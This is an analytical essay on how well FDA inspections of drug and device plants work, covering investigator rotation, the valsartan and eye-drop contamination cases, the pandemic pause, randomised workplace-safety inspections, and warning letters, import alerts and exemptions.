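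A returning investigator might also find more defects because they know where to look, which would be a detection effect. The study has some evidence against this, because returning investigators were no more likely to give an OAI. But an investigator can prompt a firm to search its records without giving it an OAI. Ball told Medical Xpress that recalls are a more objective measure than violations because they are hard to manipulate. But in The Conversation's *Recalls of medical devices and drugs are up*, he points out that managers have a lot of discretion over whether to recall a product.

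The appendix also reports that the recall hazard rose by about 22% when the same investigator returned for the next inspection, but fell by about 40% when the investigator returned after someone else had inspected the plant. This fits the idea that a visit from a different investigator helps, and it would be hard to explain if familiarity were the whole problem. The 40% estimate comes from only 423 visits, though, and is surprisingly large.

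### The estimate that rotation would cut recalls by 20%

Ball and colleagues propose that FDA either never send an investigator back to the same plant (rotation) or never send the same one twice in a row (sequencing). They estimate that rotation would prevent about 100 device recalls a year, or 20%, and add $800,000 to FDA's travel costs. If so, each avoided recall would cost only about $8,000.

The estimate is a projection from the observed risks, since no one has rotated investigators and counted the recalls. Repeat visits carry extra risk, and the estimate assumes that replacing them with first visits would remove it. That is true only if the repeat visits cause the extra recalls.

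The size of the projection is also hard to reproduce from the published counts. If recalls were spread evenly across inspections and every visit from the third onwards carried the 57% increase, the 1,285 second visits and 285 later ones would raise total recalls by about 9% above what first visits alone would produce. Rotation would then remove about 8% of recalls. To reach 20%, repeat visits would have to be concentrated at plants with many recalls, where a percentage increase adds more. The appendix shows only a weak correlation (0.17) between an investigator's familiarity with a plant and the plant's recent recalls. INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017) says that the 20% applies to all device plants, including those outside the study. That explains why 100 recalls can be 20% when the sample had only about 409 a year, but it doesn't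 explain why the projection is 20% rather than about 8%.

If the lower hazard after a gap is real, it also weakens the case for permanent rotation over sequencing, because an investigator who returns after a colleague's visit would be better than one who is new to the plant. Ball nevertheless says that rotation brings the most benefit and that FDA appears to have enough investigators to manage it.

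### Does the result carry over to drugs?

There are good reasons to expect some of this to hold for drug factories too. The same agency inspects both industries, uses the same three classes, and relies on investigators to judge records and procedures that the firm knows far better than they do. An investigator who is new to a plant should therefore have an advantage in a tablet factory as well.

But the percentages could easily differ. Device inspections can cover how the firm designed the product, which drug inspections mostly don't. In one citation in the study's appendix, FDA faulted a firm for failing to verify a design properly after changing the device's materials. The data are also two decades old, from a time when FDA inspected device plants about every two years.

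The staff turnover that GAO described has caused some unplanned rotation among drug inspectors. New recruits see a plant afresh but lack experience. In the device study, investigators' experience at other plants made little difference to recalls or to how well inspection results predicted them. Evidence from drug plants suggests that experience does affect the result a plant receives.

### How much the result depends on who inspects

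Macher, Mayo and Nickerson, in *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, examined 14,162 FDA inspections of 3,753 drug plants between 1990 and 2003. They estimated how much the probability of an OAI ("official action indicated") result depended on the individual investigator, after adjusting for the kinds of drugs a plant made, the reason for the visit, the previous result and other factors. The 783 investigators did not apply the rules in the same way.

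Some investigators were 30% more likely than the median investigator to impose a sanction, and others were 20% less likely. About 18% of investigators differed from the average by a statistically significant margin. (The draft paper prints the significance threshold as 0.5, presumably a typo for the usual 0.05, at which about 5% would differ by chance.) Inspection by one of these investigators raised the probability of an "Official Action Indicated" (OAI) classification by 17 percentage points on average, and the harshest investigator raised it by 44 points.

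Investigators' training also mattered. Those who had taken FDA's course on industrial sterilisation were 26 points more likely to give an OAI, while those who had taken the course on active ingredients were 33 points less likely, perhaps because they had learned which oddities were harmless. Investigators with 10 inspections in the previous 12 months were 20 points more likely to give an OAI than those with 5. Inspections from the year before that made no clear difference, which suggests that skill fades without recent practice.

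These effects are suspiciously large. A probability can't fall by 33 points unless it starts at 33% or more, and only 18% of FDA's drug inspections ended in OAI in fiscal 2025. The direction of each effect is easier to believe than its size. The journal version, *Regulator Heterogeneity and Endogenous Efforts to Close the Information Asymmetry Gap* (Macher, Mayo and Nickerson, 2011), keeps the central conclusion that one cannot treat FDA as a single regulator.

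In the draft's one test of prediction, plants that received an OAI at one inspection were much more likely to receive another at the next. This could mean that plants with problems continue to have them, or that investigators read the last report and arrive expecting trouble. Recall data would help distinguish between these explanations, but the draft follows plants only to their next inspection.

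Differences between investigators weaken any forecast based on inspection results. If two identical plants can get different classifications, VAI and OAI, because different people inspected them, the classification partly depends on the investigator. These differences also give rotation a drawback besides travel costs. Macher and colleagues note that FDA already tries to vary who inspects a plant so that investigators don't grow too close to firms. The results then look inconsistent to the firm. A manager may avoid improving a process that the last investigator accepted, because a stricter one could respond to the change with an OAI. Manufacturers and investigators both described this problem to the researchers, but Ball and colleagues' estimate doesn't account for it.

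### Valsartan: a finding that FDA set aside

An investigator found serious problems at a plant making the blood-pressure drug valsartan a year before recalls of the contaminated drug began in 2018. The inspection was only a partial success, because the contaminated drug kept shipping.

The plant belonged to Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical, in Linhai, China, which supplied valsartan's active ingredient to other drugmakers. In November 2011 the company approved a new process for making the ingredient, with a different solvent, to raise output and cut costs. FDA said in its warning letter, *Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical* (2018), that the company did not properly assess whether the change could create cancer-causing impurities. The new process produced N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA), a probable human carcinogen.

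FDA inspected the plant in May 2017 and issued a Form 483 with three observations. (An earlier one, from 2016, concerned a different Huahai plant, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *US FDA flagged GMP concerns at valsartan maker’s plants in two 483s* (2018).) The 2017 form is heavily redacted, but its main points are clear:

- The laboratory retested batches until they passed, without investigating why they had failed. Fierce Pharma's *FDA found big problems a year ago at Chinese plant* reports that the company blamed laboratory errors, environmental pollution and "ghost peaks".
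- It did not consistently record or measure impurities. A chromatograph, the instrument that separates the substances in a sample, draws a peak for each one, and the laboratory had left some unidentified peaks unexplained. In another test an impurity's peak merged with that of the main substance, and the laboratory counted the impurity as the desired ingredient, according to Global Key Solutions' *FDA 483*.
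- Equipment was in poor repair, and investigators found pieces of paint on some of it.

The investigator wrote that the company had left failed tests out of its official records and entered passing grades instead. He recommended a warning letter. Four months later, managers at FDA headquarters overruled him and let the company correct the problems itself, according to documents Bloomberg obtained through public-records requests (*How a Tainted Heart Drug Made in China Slipped Past the FDA*, 2019). Bloomberg doesn't give the inspection's final classification, but it was probably VAI, which the FDA defines as leaving the corrections to the firm.

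The managers' reasons were that FDA had found no violations at the plant in 2010 and 2014 and that the questionable tests had not affected the final products. The clean record should have carried less weight than it did, because the 2014 inspection found no violations even though the company had approved the process that produced NDMA more than two years earlier. An FDA spokeswoman told Bloomberg that the agency had considered the inspection findings and the company's proposed corrections when deciding what to do.

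In June 2018 a customer testing valsartan noticed an unknown peak, which turned out to be NDMA. FDA inspected the plant again in July and August and made its first observations about the process change itself, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA berates Chinese drugmaker tied to global valsartan recall*. FDA put the plant on import alert in September and sent the warning letter in November, 18 months after its investigator first found grounds for one.

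### Would a warning letter have stopped it?

A warning letter in September 2017, nine months before the customer's complaint, might have led to earlier discovery of the NDMA. It would probably have blocked new approvals from the plant, but it would not in itself have stopped sales of the valsartan already on the market. The main benefit would have been outside review, since firms that receive a warning letter often have to let outsiders examine their testing methods, and this might have revealed the impurity. But FDA estimated that the NDMA may have been in the drug for up to four years, so even a successful warning letter would have come after most of the exposure.

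The investigator's findings also don't show that he had seen traces of NDMA. The form concealed the names of the drugs, and the ghost peaks came from a different kind of test than the one that later revealed the contamination. He had found a laboratory that ignored results it couldn't explain. The 2018 warning letter describes the same habit in the valsartan tests. The company had noticed a peak where NDMA would be expected, dismissed it as noise and investigated no further. Test records from 2012 showed similar peaks.

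FDA's defence is that NDMA was hard to find. In RAPS's *FDA takes steps to address root causes*, FDA's leaders say that neither regulators nor industry had fully understood how this process could form NDMA, and that the standard test results investigators review did not readily reveal it. FDA had to develop new methods to measure it. Other manufacturers' valsartan also contained NDMA, though in smaller amounts. But FDA acknowledged that it had long known some manufacturing processes could form impurities that damage DNA. In its warning letter, it also rejected Huahai's argument that predicting NDMA went beyond normal industry practice.

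Both accounts can be true. An investigator can find an impurity in a firm's records only if the firm ran a test that can detect it. Even without such a test, the investigator can notice that the firm ignores odd results, which makes an undetected impurity more likely.

The harm was probably smaller than FDA first feared. The agency's cancer estimate assumed that patients took the highest dose from contaminated batches every day, but FDA later said the vast majority of exposed patients had received much less NDMA than that (Brennan 2019, *FDA Clarifies Impurity Risks From ARB Recalls*).

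In a study like the one on device plants, the 2017 inspection would probably count as evidence that findings don't predict recalls, because FDA classified it as VAI and a global recall followed. Yet the investigator had been right to worry. Information the investigator had can be lost in FDA's final class, so forecasts based on that class may understate how much investigators know. Comparing both the investigators' original recommendations and the final classes with later recalls would show how often managers are right to overrule investigators. The valsartan case can't show this, because reporters looked for that inspection report only after the recall.

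## Whether plants follow the rules better when inspected more often

If inspections keep standards up, a plant should follow the rules most closely just after a visit and less closely as time passes. *Decay, shock, and renewal* (Anand, Gray and Siemsen, 2012) looked for that pattern in FDA inspection records that tracked drug plants around the world over time.

They found that adherence to operational routines, the everyday steps that keep a product consistent, tends to decay. The decay was widespread, though its extent varied a lot between plants. FDA inspections and acquisitions halted it, while mergers seemed to cause it. In the University of Illinois' *Tendency of operational routines to falter is widespread but fixable*, Anand attributes this difference to the buyer in an acquisition usually being a healthier firm with better quality control, while a merger distracts people with fights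 over who is in charge and fears about their jobs. Firms with several plants suffered less decay than firms with one, according to the Medical Industry Leadership Institute's *Better, But for How Long?* (2014).

Plants can also do some of the checking and enforcement themselves. The trade magazine Pharma Manufacturing reports that senior managers at the plants with the best compliance records enforced routines even under cost pressure and ran internal checks. Siemsen recommends mock inspections that involve high-level managers.

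The paper's abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size. The benefit of extra visits may diminish, because the model uses the logarithm of the time since the last inspection, as a correction to one of the paper's tables shows (Anand, Gray and Siemsen, in *Erratum*). With a logarithm, each doubling of the gap adds the same amount of decay. Going from a visit every four years to one every two years takes one extra visit per four years. Going from there to annual visits takes two more and gains no more than the first step did. But the researchers chose the logarithm, so this pattern is partly an assumption. The correction also changes one estimate from −0.037 to 0.037. That estimate adjusts the effect of time according to the plant's previous result, so it can't show on its own how much an extra year matters.

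### Could something other than decay explain the pattern?

The study measures a plant's compliance only when FDA inspects it, and a longer gap between inspections gives investigators more to find. Suppose a plant makes three serious record-keeping errors every year, and investigators read every record since the last visit. They would find six errors after two years and 12 after four, although the plant is no worse. Real investigators read only a sample, so the distortion is smaller, but it still makes a stable plant look as if its compliance had worsened.

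FDA also doesn't set the gaps between inspections at random. According to Pharma Manufacturing, Macher found that plants with an OAI on their record were 13% more likely to be inspected. That brings bad plants into the data after short gaps, which would hide any decline in compliance over longer gaps, so the finding is more convincing. But if FDA left a plant alone for years and returned only after a tip-off, the data would exaggerate the decline.

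Richard Manning, an economist who reviewed the study for the Medical Industry Leadership Institute, found the central result unsurprising. He wanted to know whether compliance decays faster at makers of generics or injectable drugs, but the data couldn't support comparisons beyond the US and Europe. A larger gap for patients is that the study measures how well plants follow routines rather than how many defective drugs they ship.

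### The pandemic pause

In March 2020 FDA stopped nearly all inspections because of COVID-19. In the rest of that fiscal year it carried out only three abroad, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA's future inspection plans need to address issues presented by COVID-19 backlog*. Normal inspections resumed in July 2021 at home and began to resume in March 2022 abroad. GAO's counts show how unevenly the pause fell:

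| Fiscal year | US | India | China | All foreign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 694 | 305 | 167 | 977 |
| 2020 | 376 | 155 | 30 | 374 |
| 2021 | 306 | 9 | 25 | 59 |
| 2022 | 487 | 83 | 17 | 276 |
| 2023 | 444 | 212 | 90 | 621 |

The fall in FDA inspections between 2019 and 2022 looks like a natural experiment, an event that changes who gets inspected for reasons unrelated to how good the plants are. *FDA Global Drug Inspections* (Cuddy, Lu and Ridley, 2023), which covers 2012 to 2022, found that foreign inspections in 2022 were 79% below their 2019 level and domestic ones 35% below. (GAO's fiscal-year counts show falls of 72% and 30%.) Drug production and imports did not fall by a similar amount, so American patients kept taking medicines from plants that FDA had stopped inspecting.

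FDA's budget and staffing held steady throughout. The number of days its staff spent inspecting had recovered, but they were visiting fewer plants, according to *Professors Say the FDA Should Resume Rate of Inspections*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business.

Meanwhile, inspection results got worse. Eglovitch (2023) reports in *FDA's lack of onsite inspections may have compromised drug quality, study says* that 14% of domestic and 9% of foreign inspections ended in OAI in 2019, and that both shares had doubled by 2021. Cuddy and colleagues write that plants follow the rules less closely as the time since their last inspection grows, and that the delay "could have exposed US consumers to lower-quality products". That would fit with the decay Anand and colleagues describe. But the rise in bad results is weak evidence of decay, because FDA changed which plants it visited.

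### Why the share of bad results rose

GAO reports that the OAI share of inspections rose from 13% in fiscal 2019 to 30% in fiscal 2021. But FDA did so few inspections in 2021 that the number of OAI results fell by about half, from about 217 to about 110. The number of inspections with a better result fell by 82%, from about 1,454 to about 255.

The pandemic shift from routine to for-cause visits could produce the whole rise by itself. Suppose that 45% of for-cause inspections end in OAI and 8% of all others do, in every year. If for-cause inspections make up 14% of the total, the overall OAI share is

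0.14 × 45% + 0.86 × 8% ≈ 13%

If they make up 60%, it is

0.60 × 45% + 0.40 × 8% ≈ 30%

The share rises from 13% to 30% without any plant changing. The 45%, the 8% and the two mixes are invented, but GAO found that for-cause inspections outnumbered surveillance inspections in fiscal 2021. Cuddy and colleagues recognise the problem, and found that the plants FDA inspected during the pandemic were nearly twice as likely as those it didn't inspect to have a history of objectionable conditions.

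The study also rules out advance notice as an explanation for the increase in citations. FDA notified every plant before inspections in this period, which should have helped plants hide their problems and so lowered the number of citations. But the study also found that FDA was spending more resources on each inspection. An investigator with more days at a plant has more time to find violations, so some of the increase may reflect better detection.

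None of this shows that standards held up. FDA made so few visits that neither the fall in OAI results from 217 to 110 nor the rise in their share is evidence that compliance changed.

Routine inspections provided a better test when they resumed, because many plants had gone years without one. More than 80% of the surveillance inspections FDA planned for fiscal 2022 were for its backlog, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *FDA & Foreign Mfg Inspections* (2022). GAO describes the backlog as plants that FDA had never inspected or hadn't inspected in five years. If standards had fallen sharply without inspections, the OAI share should have stayed high as investigators worked through these plants. Instead, GAO found that it was back to about its pre-pandemic level in fiscal 2023.

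This is evidence against a large, widespread decline, and it deserves more weight than the alarming figures for 2021. It can't rule out a smaller decline, because FDA's investigators were less experienced by 2023 and may have missed more problems, and plants that knew inspections would resume had time to clean up.

In 2024, the Associated Press counted roughly 2,000 plants that FDA still hadn't inspected since before the pandemic, according to PharmaVoice. The count leaves out inspections for new drug approvals, so FDA may have visited some of those plants more recently. It also leaves out new plants waiting for their first inspection (Fortune (2024)). FDA replied that only 6% of the sites it inspected in 2023 had serious problems. That is well below the OAI share GAO describes, so FDA was presumably counting something else.

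### Did the pause harm patients?

No published study seems to have tested whether the pause led to more recalls, defects or injuries. One could compare plants due for a routine visit in early 2020, just before the pause began, with similar plants due just after it began. The two groups would differ only in when their visits were due, so any later difference in defects would probably reflect the missed visit. The comparison would still need to account for remote checks, because FDA kept requesting records and reading foreign regulators' reports during the pause.

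Comparing foreign plants with American ones would be easier but less convincing. Foreign plants lost far more inspections, but the pandemic also affected their workers, suppliers and shipping differently.

The Heritage Foundation's *Errant FDA Policy and Dramatic Rise of Device and Drug Recalls* attributes a rapid rise in drug recalls since 2020 to the pause in inspections and the remote inspections that followed. It relies on raw counts with no comparison group. It also says that no inspections occurred when COVID-19 emerged, although FDA carried out hundreds. Hand sanitisers and sunscreens account for much of the rise. Fewer inspections should also mean fewer recalls that start with an inspection, so even a careful study of recalls could miss harm from the pause.

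### A plant that FDA had never visited

The contaminated eye drops of 2022–23 are the obvious example of harm from an uninspected plant. Global Pharma Healthcare made them in Tamil Nadu, India, and American distributors sold them as artificial tears under the names EzriCare and Delsam Pharma. According to RAPS, the outbreak of drug-resistant infections affected over 80 patients, of whom four died and 14 lost vision.

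The distributors announced the first recall on 3 February 2023, and FDA investigators reached the plant on 20 February. This was FDA's first visit, according to agency records (Medical Xpress (2023)). Fortune (2023) also reports this, and adds that the outbreak led FDA to inspect a second Indian eye-drop plant for the first time.

Some over-the-counter products need no approval, so a plant that makes only those can start shipping to the US without a preapproval inspection. Its first inspection then depends on the routine programme, which nearly stopped during the pandemic.

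Investigators found fairly basic problems at Global Pharma. PBS reports that the walls, floors and ceilings were hard to clean, equipment on the filling machine was uncovered, and the plant checked bottles for leaks only by looking at them. An earlier visit might well have found the same problems. But these investigators already knew the drops were under suspicion, and a routine visit might have missed some of the problems or left the plant to correct them.

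India's health ministry disputed FDA's findings and said that samples of the firm's drops showed no contamination (Vision Monday). But the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found the outbreak strain in bottles that infected patients had opened. Patients can contaminate an open bottle themselves, but that would hardly explain why bottles from different patients contained the same rare strain.

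The Global Pharma outbreak is weak evidence about how often plants should be inspected. FDA had not inspected the plant before, so compliance could not have slipped since an earlier visit. The case therefore supports inspecting plants before they ship sterile products more than it supports returning to known plants more often. The pause in inspections may not have mattered, because FDA might not have reached this plant by 2022 even without it. We also can't learn much about the risk of never-inspected plants from this one case without knowing how many others did not cause outbreaks.

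### What random inspections did for workplace safety

The best evidence that inspections can change what happens inside a firm comes from workplace safety, where regulators have picked some firms for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones that weren't inspected. Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. There was no sign that inspections reduced jobs or sales, or made firms less likely to survive.

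The study used a difference-in-differences method, which compares changes in injuries at inspected and uninspected firms instead of injury levels. If injuries fell by 5% at uninspected firms and by 14% at inspected ones over the same years, the estimated effect of inspection would be the difference, 9 points. The data ran from 1996 to 2006, and the injury counts came from workers' compensation claims. Using claims gives the study a big advantage over research on drug recalls because claims, unlike recalls, don't automatically rise when inspectors look harder.

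The study is not quite a randomised trial. The researchers knew which firms the regulator had drawn at random but not the full pool, so they built the comparison group by matching on industry, region and other traits. Inspectors also had some discretion to skip firms on the random list, so a few skipped firms may have ended up among the controls. The US Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* therefore rates the causal evidence as moderate, though it notes that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand.

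A later study by the same team relied on a true lottery, which the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had used to choose which workplaces with unusually high injury rates to inspect. The researchers followed 13,251 workplaces in the lottery. Being chosen for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over the inspection year and the next three, according to Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the study. The result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07).

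OSHA inspected only about 80% of the workplaces chosen by the lottery, so the effect per inspection was about 3% / 0.80, or 4%. It also inspected 24% of those not chosen within the next three years. Allowing roughly for that gives 3% / (0.80 − 0.24), or about 5%. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, report a larger effect from what appears to be the same lottery, with 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years, or 9%. Even with a lottery, the estimate can range from 4% to 9% depending on the method.

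Johnson and colleagues also estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by visiting the workplaces where an inspection would help most. Visiting those with the highest expected injuries would have prevented nearly as many. This is mildly encouraging for FDA, which prioritizes the riskiest plants without knowing which of them an inspection would improve.

These figures leave out deterrence, because the uninspected workplaces also knew that an inspector might come. The percentages also can't be applied directly to drug plants, because workers notice an unguarded machine and can complain about it, while people outside a drug plant may never notice a weak tablet.

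### What a similar trial of drug inspections would need

FDA already can't visit most plants in any given year, so a lottery would not have to reduce the number of inspections. FDA could keep inspecting the highest-risk plants, plants it has never inspected and any plant that has drawn a complaint. For plants in the middle of the risk ranking, a lottery would decide which get a visit this year and which wait, say, three years. If a waiting plant showed a warning sign, FDA would inspect it anyway, and researchers would still count it in its original group, as in the OSHA study. FDA has some experience with field experiments, since it is already comparing unannounced and preannounced visits in India and China.

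The harder problem is that recorded drug defects are rare. For a rare event, the number of plants each group needs is roughly

n = 7.85 × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₁ − r₂)²

where r₁ and r₂ are the average number of events per plant without and with the extra inspection. The 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level.

FDA's list had 4,743 plants in fiscal 2024, and there were 260 recalls that year, or about 0.055 per plant per year and 0.16 over three years. If inspection cut recalls by 9.4%, as it cut injuries in California, a trial would need about 10,000 plants in each group to detect the effect, and FDA's whole list is half that size. Detecting a 25% cut would take about 1,300 plants per group, which is possible but would include most of the plants on the list. The OSHA researchers could detect an effect much more easily because their workplaces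 averaged about five serious injuries a year.

Recalls are a poor outcome to measure, because a newly inspected plant may catch more of its own defects and so recall more drugs. Laboratory tests of drugs bought from pharmacies would avoid this problem if the laboratory didn't know which group each plant was in. If 6% of samples normally failed, as in FDA's quality surveillance, detecting a 25% reduction in that rate would take about 3,500 tests per group. FDA reported fewer than 650 such tests from 2018 to 2024. Recording how far each drug is from its target dose, instead of just pass or fail, would get more information from each test and so require fewer samples.

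The trial could measure compliance more cheaply if FDA inspected only a random sample of plants from both groups at the end. Investigators would not know which plants had the earlier visit, and they would examine records from the same recent period at each plant. This would avoid counting extra violations that accumulated only because a plant had waited longer, and would directly test whether routines decay between inspections.

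The cost of the analysis shouldn't be an obstacle. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) estimated that the OSHA study would cost only about $153,000, because the lottery had already taken place and agencies already held the data. FDA would also have to pay for the laboratory tests and the closing inspections. It could save money on the visits by testing its new one-day assessments, which its then commissioner, Marty Makary, announced in May 2026 (Richardson and Snow, *One Day at a Time*, 2026). A lottery among lower-risk plants would show whether such short visits change anything before FDA relies on them more widely.

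## What warning letters and import alerts achieve

When an inspection finds serious enough problems, FDA can send the plant a warning letter, stop its products at the border with an import alert, or both. A warning letter is meant to get the plant to fix its problems, so it should be judged by whether the plant improves afterwards. An import alert can protect American patients even if the plant fixes nothing, because it keeps suspect drugs out of the country.

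### From the inspection to the letter

FDA's internal manual gives staff 15 working days after an inspection to recommend a warning letter, and the relevant FDA centre another 15 to approve it. But *Inside Warning Letters* (Li and Gibbs, 2025) found an average of 124 days across the 3,678 letters FDA had issued since January 2020. Most of those letters had nothing to do with drug factories, though. FDA's tobacco centre issued 1,237 of them, and only 851 cited CGMP violations.

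Congress requires FDA to publish timings for drug plants every year, and these are longer still. FDA's medians for fiscal 2024 are below. In a regulatory meeting, FDA confronts a company about its violations, sometimes instead of sending a letter.

| FDA's action | Days from Form 483 to action | Days from action to resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Warning letter | 183 | 1,722 |
| Import alert | 159 | 1,455 |
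| Regulatory meeting | 168 | 967 |

These medians come from only 27 actions in the first column and 23 in the second, all at plants named in a pending drug application. The figures in the first column are probably too low, because FDA counted only inspections that took place and led to action within the same fiscal year. A plant inspected in June that received its letter in December was left out.

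Import alerts took roughly half as long to issue as warning letters in the three years to fiscal 2018, according to the data company Redica. By 2024 the gap was only 24 days, and for drugs already in shortage, import alerts were slower (187 days against 178). Regulators may have spent longer considering the effect on supply, but there were so few cases that one or two unusual plants could also explain the difference.

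### Why most letters stay open

FDA closes a warning letter once it is satisfied that the firm has corrected the violations, usually after another inspection. The median wait of 1,722 days is 4.7 years, so a typical letter closed in fiscal 2024 dates from 2019. The pandemic pause in inspections probably accounts for part of the wait.

Li and Gibbs found a much shorter average of 486 days, but the two figures aren't comparable. Theirs covers all the products FDA regulates, and because it includes only letters sent since 2020, it can't include one that took six years to close. Both figures also leave out letters that FDA never closed. If FDA closes one letter after a year and never closes nine others, the average time to close-out is one year. In Li and Gibbs's data, FDA had closed 431 letters, or 11.7%. Some of the rest were too recent to close. Without the letters from 2025, none of which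 FDA had closed, the share rises to about 13%. The share was 17.8% in 2011.

Drug plants seem to have done better than that in the past. Contract Pharma (2017) counted 16 letters to drug plants in 2014, and FDA had closed 11 of them by mid-2017.

The share of warning letters that FDA closes out is a poor guide to how often the letters work, because the published figures don't distinguish a plant that has fixed its problems and is waiting for an inspector from one that ignored the letter. FDA often has to reinspect a plant before it can close the letter, and it is short of investigators. But it also acknowledges that some firms choose not to fix their problems, or never fix them adequately.

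### Do plants improve after a letter?

No published study seems to have tested whether warning letters lead to fewer recalls or defects. FDA doesn't appear to publish how many drug plants pass their first reinspection after a letter, or how many receive a second one. The closest evidence is from Macher and colleagues, who found that a plant with one OAI was much more likely to get another at its next inspection. But their finding covers all OAI results from 1990 to 2003, not just warning letters, and it can't show how those plants would have done if FDA had taken no action.

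Some plants have improved after enforcement and others have not. Cavazzoni, then head of FDA's drug division, described one success in *The State of Pharmaceutical Quality* (2023). Several inspections of a large generics manufacturer, which she did not name, ended in VAI. FDA raised its concerns at regulatory meetings and the firm promised to fix the whole system, but the repairs didn't work and the problems came back. Recalls, a warning letter and an outside audit followed. The firm then changed key managers and replaced its old production lines with modern sealed ones, and by the time she wrote it had stayed compliant for nearly ten years. Meetings and promises weren't enough, but it is impossible to tell whether the letter, the recalls or the audit made the firm change. FDA also picked this example to show the industry what success looks like.

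ProPublica reports that in June 2025, FDA investigators found almost the same deficiencies at Sun Pharma's plant in Halol, India, as they had 11 years earlier, including dirty equipment and impurities in injectable drugs. They found these problems even though FDA had inspected the plant several times in between and had banned its exports.

A better test would compare plants that received a letter with similar plants that had only a regulatory meeting. By FDA's figures, the median case handled by a meeting was resolved in 967 days, far sooner than the median case with a letter. But FDA presumably holds meetings with firms whose violations are milder or whose managers it trusts more, and such firms would recover sooner anyway. A researcher would need cases in which FDA could easily have chosen either, and it isn't clear how many of those there are. Scott and Gillibrand (2025), who lead the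 Senate's aging committee, asked FDA how many meetings it had held since 2020 in place of a letter or import alert.

The number of letters FDA sends can't replace such a study. FDA's *Office of Compliance 2025 Annual Report* (2026) counts 314 warning letters about human drugs in 2025 and describes this as a surge. More than 180 concerned unapproved or misbranded drugs, and the recipients included 58 telehealth companies. Just over 120 letters went to manufacturing plants for adulterated drugs, compared with 105 quality-related letters in fiscal 2024.

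A rise in warning letters doesn't necessarily mean that plants got worse, either. Eglovitch notes that letters based on inspections rose by 21% in fiscal 2024 because FDA carried out more inspections. Inspections rose by 27%, so FDA sent slightly fewer letters per inspection than the year before.

### How a plant gets on and off the import alert list

A foreign plant can be placed on an import alert for failing or refusing an inspection, for making a product that fails a laboratory test, or as a result of a request for records. Records requests led to most of the quality-related additions in fiscal 2024. Eglovitch reports that makers of over-the-counter drugs were usually added because their records revealed deficiencies, while makers of non-sterile active ingredients were usually added because they never replied.

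FDA learns nothing about the quality of a plant that doesn't reply. Blocking its products is still a sensible precaution, but it shouldn't count as finding a bad factory. Some of these firms may already have stopped shipping to the US, in which case the alert protects nobody.

FDA often uses warning letters and import alerts together. In fiscal 2025 it sent 22 warning letters after records requests, and in 20 of them it noted that the firm was on import alert, according to BioProcess Online (2026).

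Import alerts appear to be increasing. Claud and Schwartz reported import alerts for 75 plants in fiscal 2024. For fiscal 2025, Jill Furman, who directs compliance in FDA's drug division, reported 126 import alerts and called this a significant increase (RAPS 2025). The two figures may not be comparable, because Furman may not have been counting plants. FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality FY2025*, published in 2026, doesn't resolve this, because its contents page no longer lists the enforcement section that the previous edition had.

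To get off the list, a plant that failed an inspection must correct the violations and usually pass another inspection. The median of 1,455 days is about four years. Many plants eventually get off the list. ProPublica compiled a list of banned factories whose drugs FDA had exempted since 2013, and most of them are no longer banned. This is some evidence that bans can lead to repairs, though it reflects FDA's judgement of the plants rather than tests of their drugs. These factories also had unusually strong reasons to make repairs because they were important suppliers to the American market, whereas a small firm might sell elsewhere instead.

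### Keeping drugs out without fixing the plant

Suppose Americans take 100 million tablets of some drug each year. A bad plant makes 10 million of them, and 2% of its tablets are defective. Other plants make the rest, and 0.2% of those are defective. If FDA bans the bad plant, the others make up the shortfall, and the bad plant sells its tablets in other countries.

| What happens | Defective tablets reaching Americans | Defective tablets the plant sells elsewhere |
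|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 380,000 | 0 |
| FDA bans the plant | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| FDA bans it but exempts half its output | 290,000 | 100,000 |
| The plant improves to match the others | 200,000 | 0 |

A complete import ban protects American patients as well as fully fixing the factory would. It also takes effect at once and doesn't depend on the firm's cooperation. But the factory remains as bad as before, and its tablets may now go to patients in other countries.

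If the other plants can't make up the shortfall, some patients go without. To limit this, FDA has let in some of the banned plant's drugs, which removes part of the protection. In the example, exempting half the plant's output halves the protection.

### The drugs FDA let through

A 2025 ProPublica investigation found that since 2013 FDA had exempted at least 150 drugs or ingredients made at more than 20 banned factories, nearly all of them in India. Some exemptions lasted for years. FDA told the reporters it had no comprehensive list, so they reconstructed one from archived copies of the import alerts.

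FDA granted each exemption because it feared a shortage. A small group in its drug division gave its opinion whenever the division's compliance staff wanted to penalise a plant. The group sometimes tried to get other manufacturers to produce more, and sometimes decided that only an exemption would keep patients supplied. When FDA no longer feared a shortage, it withdrew the exemption, and the ban then applied to that drug too.

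In 2022 three inspectors spent two weeks at the Halol plant. They found what looked like metal shavings on equipment, water leaking near areas where workers made sterile drugs, and records of "blackish" contaminated vials that had gone to the US. FDA banned the plant's exports but exempted more than a dozen of its drugs, five of which were still exempt in mid-2025. The two Intas plants that FDA banned in 2023 received more than 50 exemptions between them, 24 of which were still in effect.

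FDA did not routinely test the exempted drugs or search its own database for signs that they were harming people. ProPublica searched the database and found more than 600 complaints about exempted drugs from the Sun plant and the two Intas plants, mentioning about 70 hospitalisations and nine deaths. Adverse event reports like these can't show that the drugs hurt anyone, and FDA had received complaints about other manufacturers' versions of some of the same drugs. But the complaints are a reason to test the exempted drugs.

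FDA replied that it evaluated each exemption thoroughly and required extra checks before the drugs shipped. The firms had to test the drugs further, in some cases at an independent laboratory, and hire outside consultants to verify the results. One former official argued that these drugs were safer than one would expect from their factory's record, because they received more testing and independent scrutiny than usual. Janet Woodcock, who ran the drug division for most of this period, defended the exemptions as "a practical approach". She said that without them, FDA might have had to turn to a completely unknown manufacturer.

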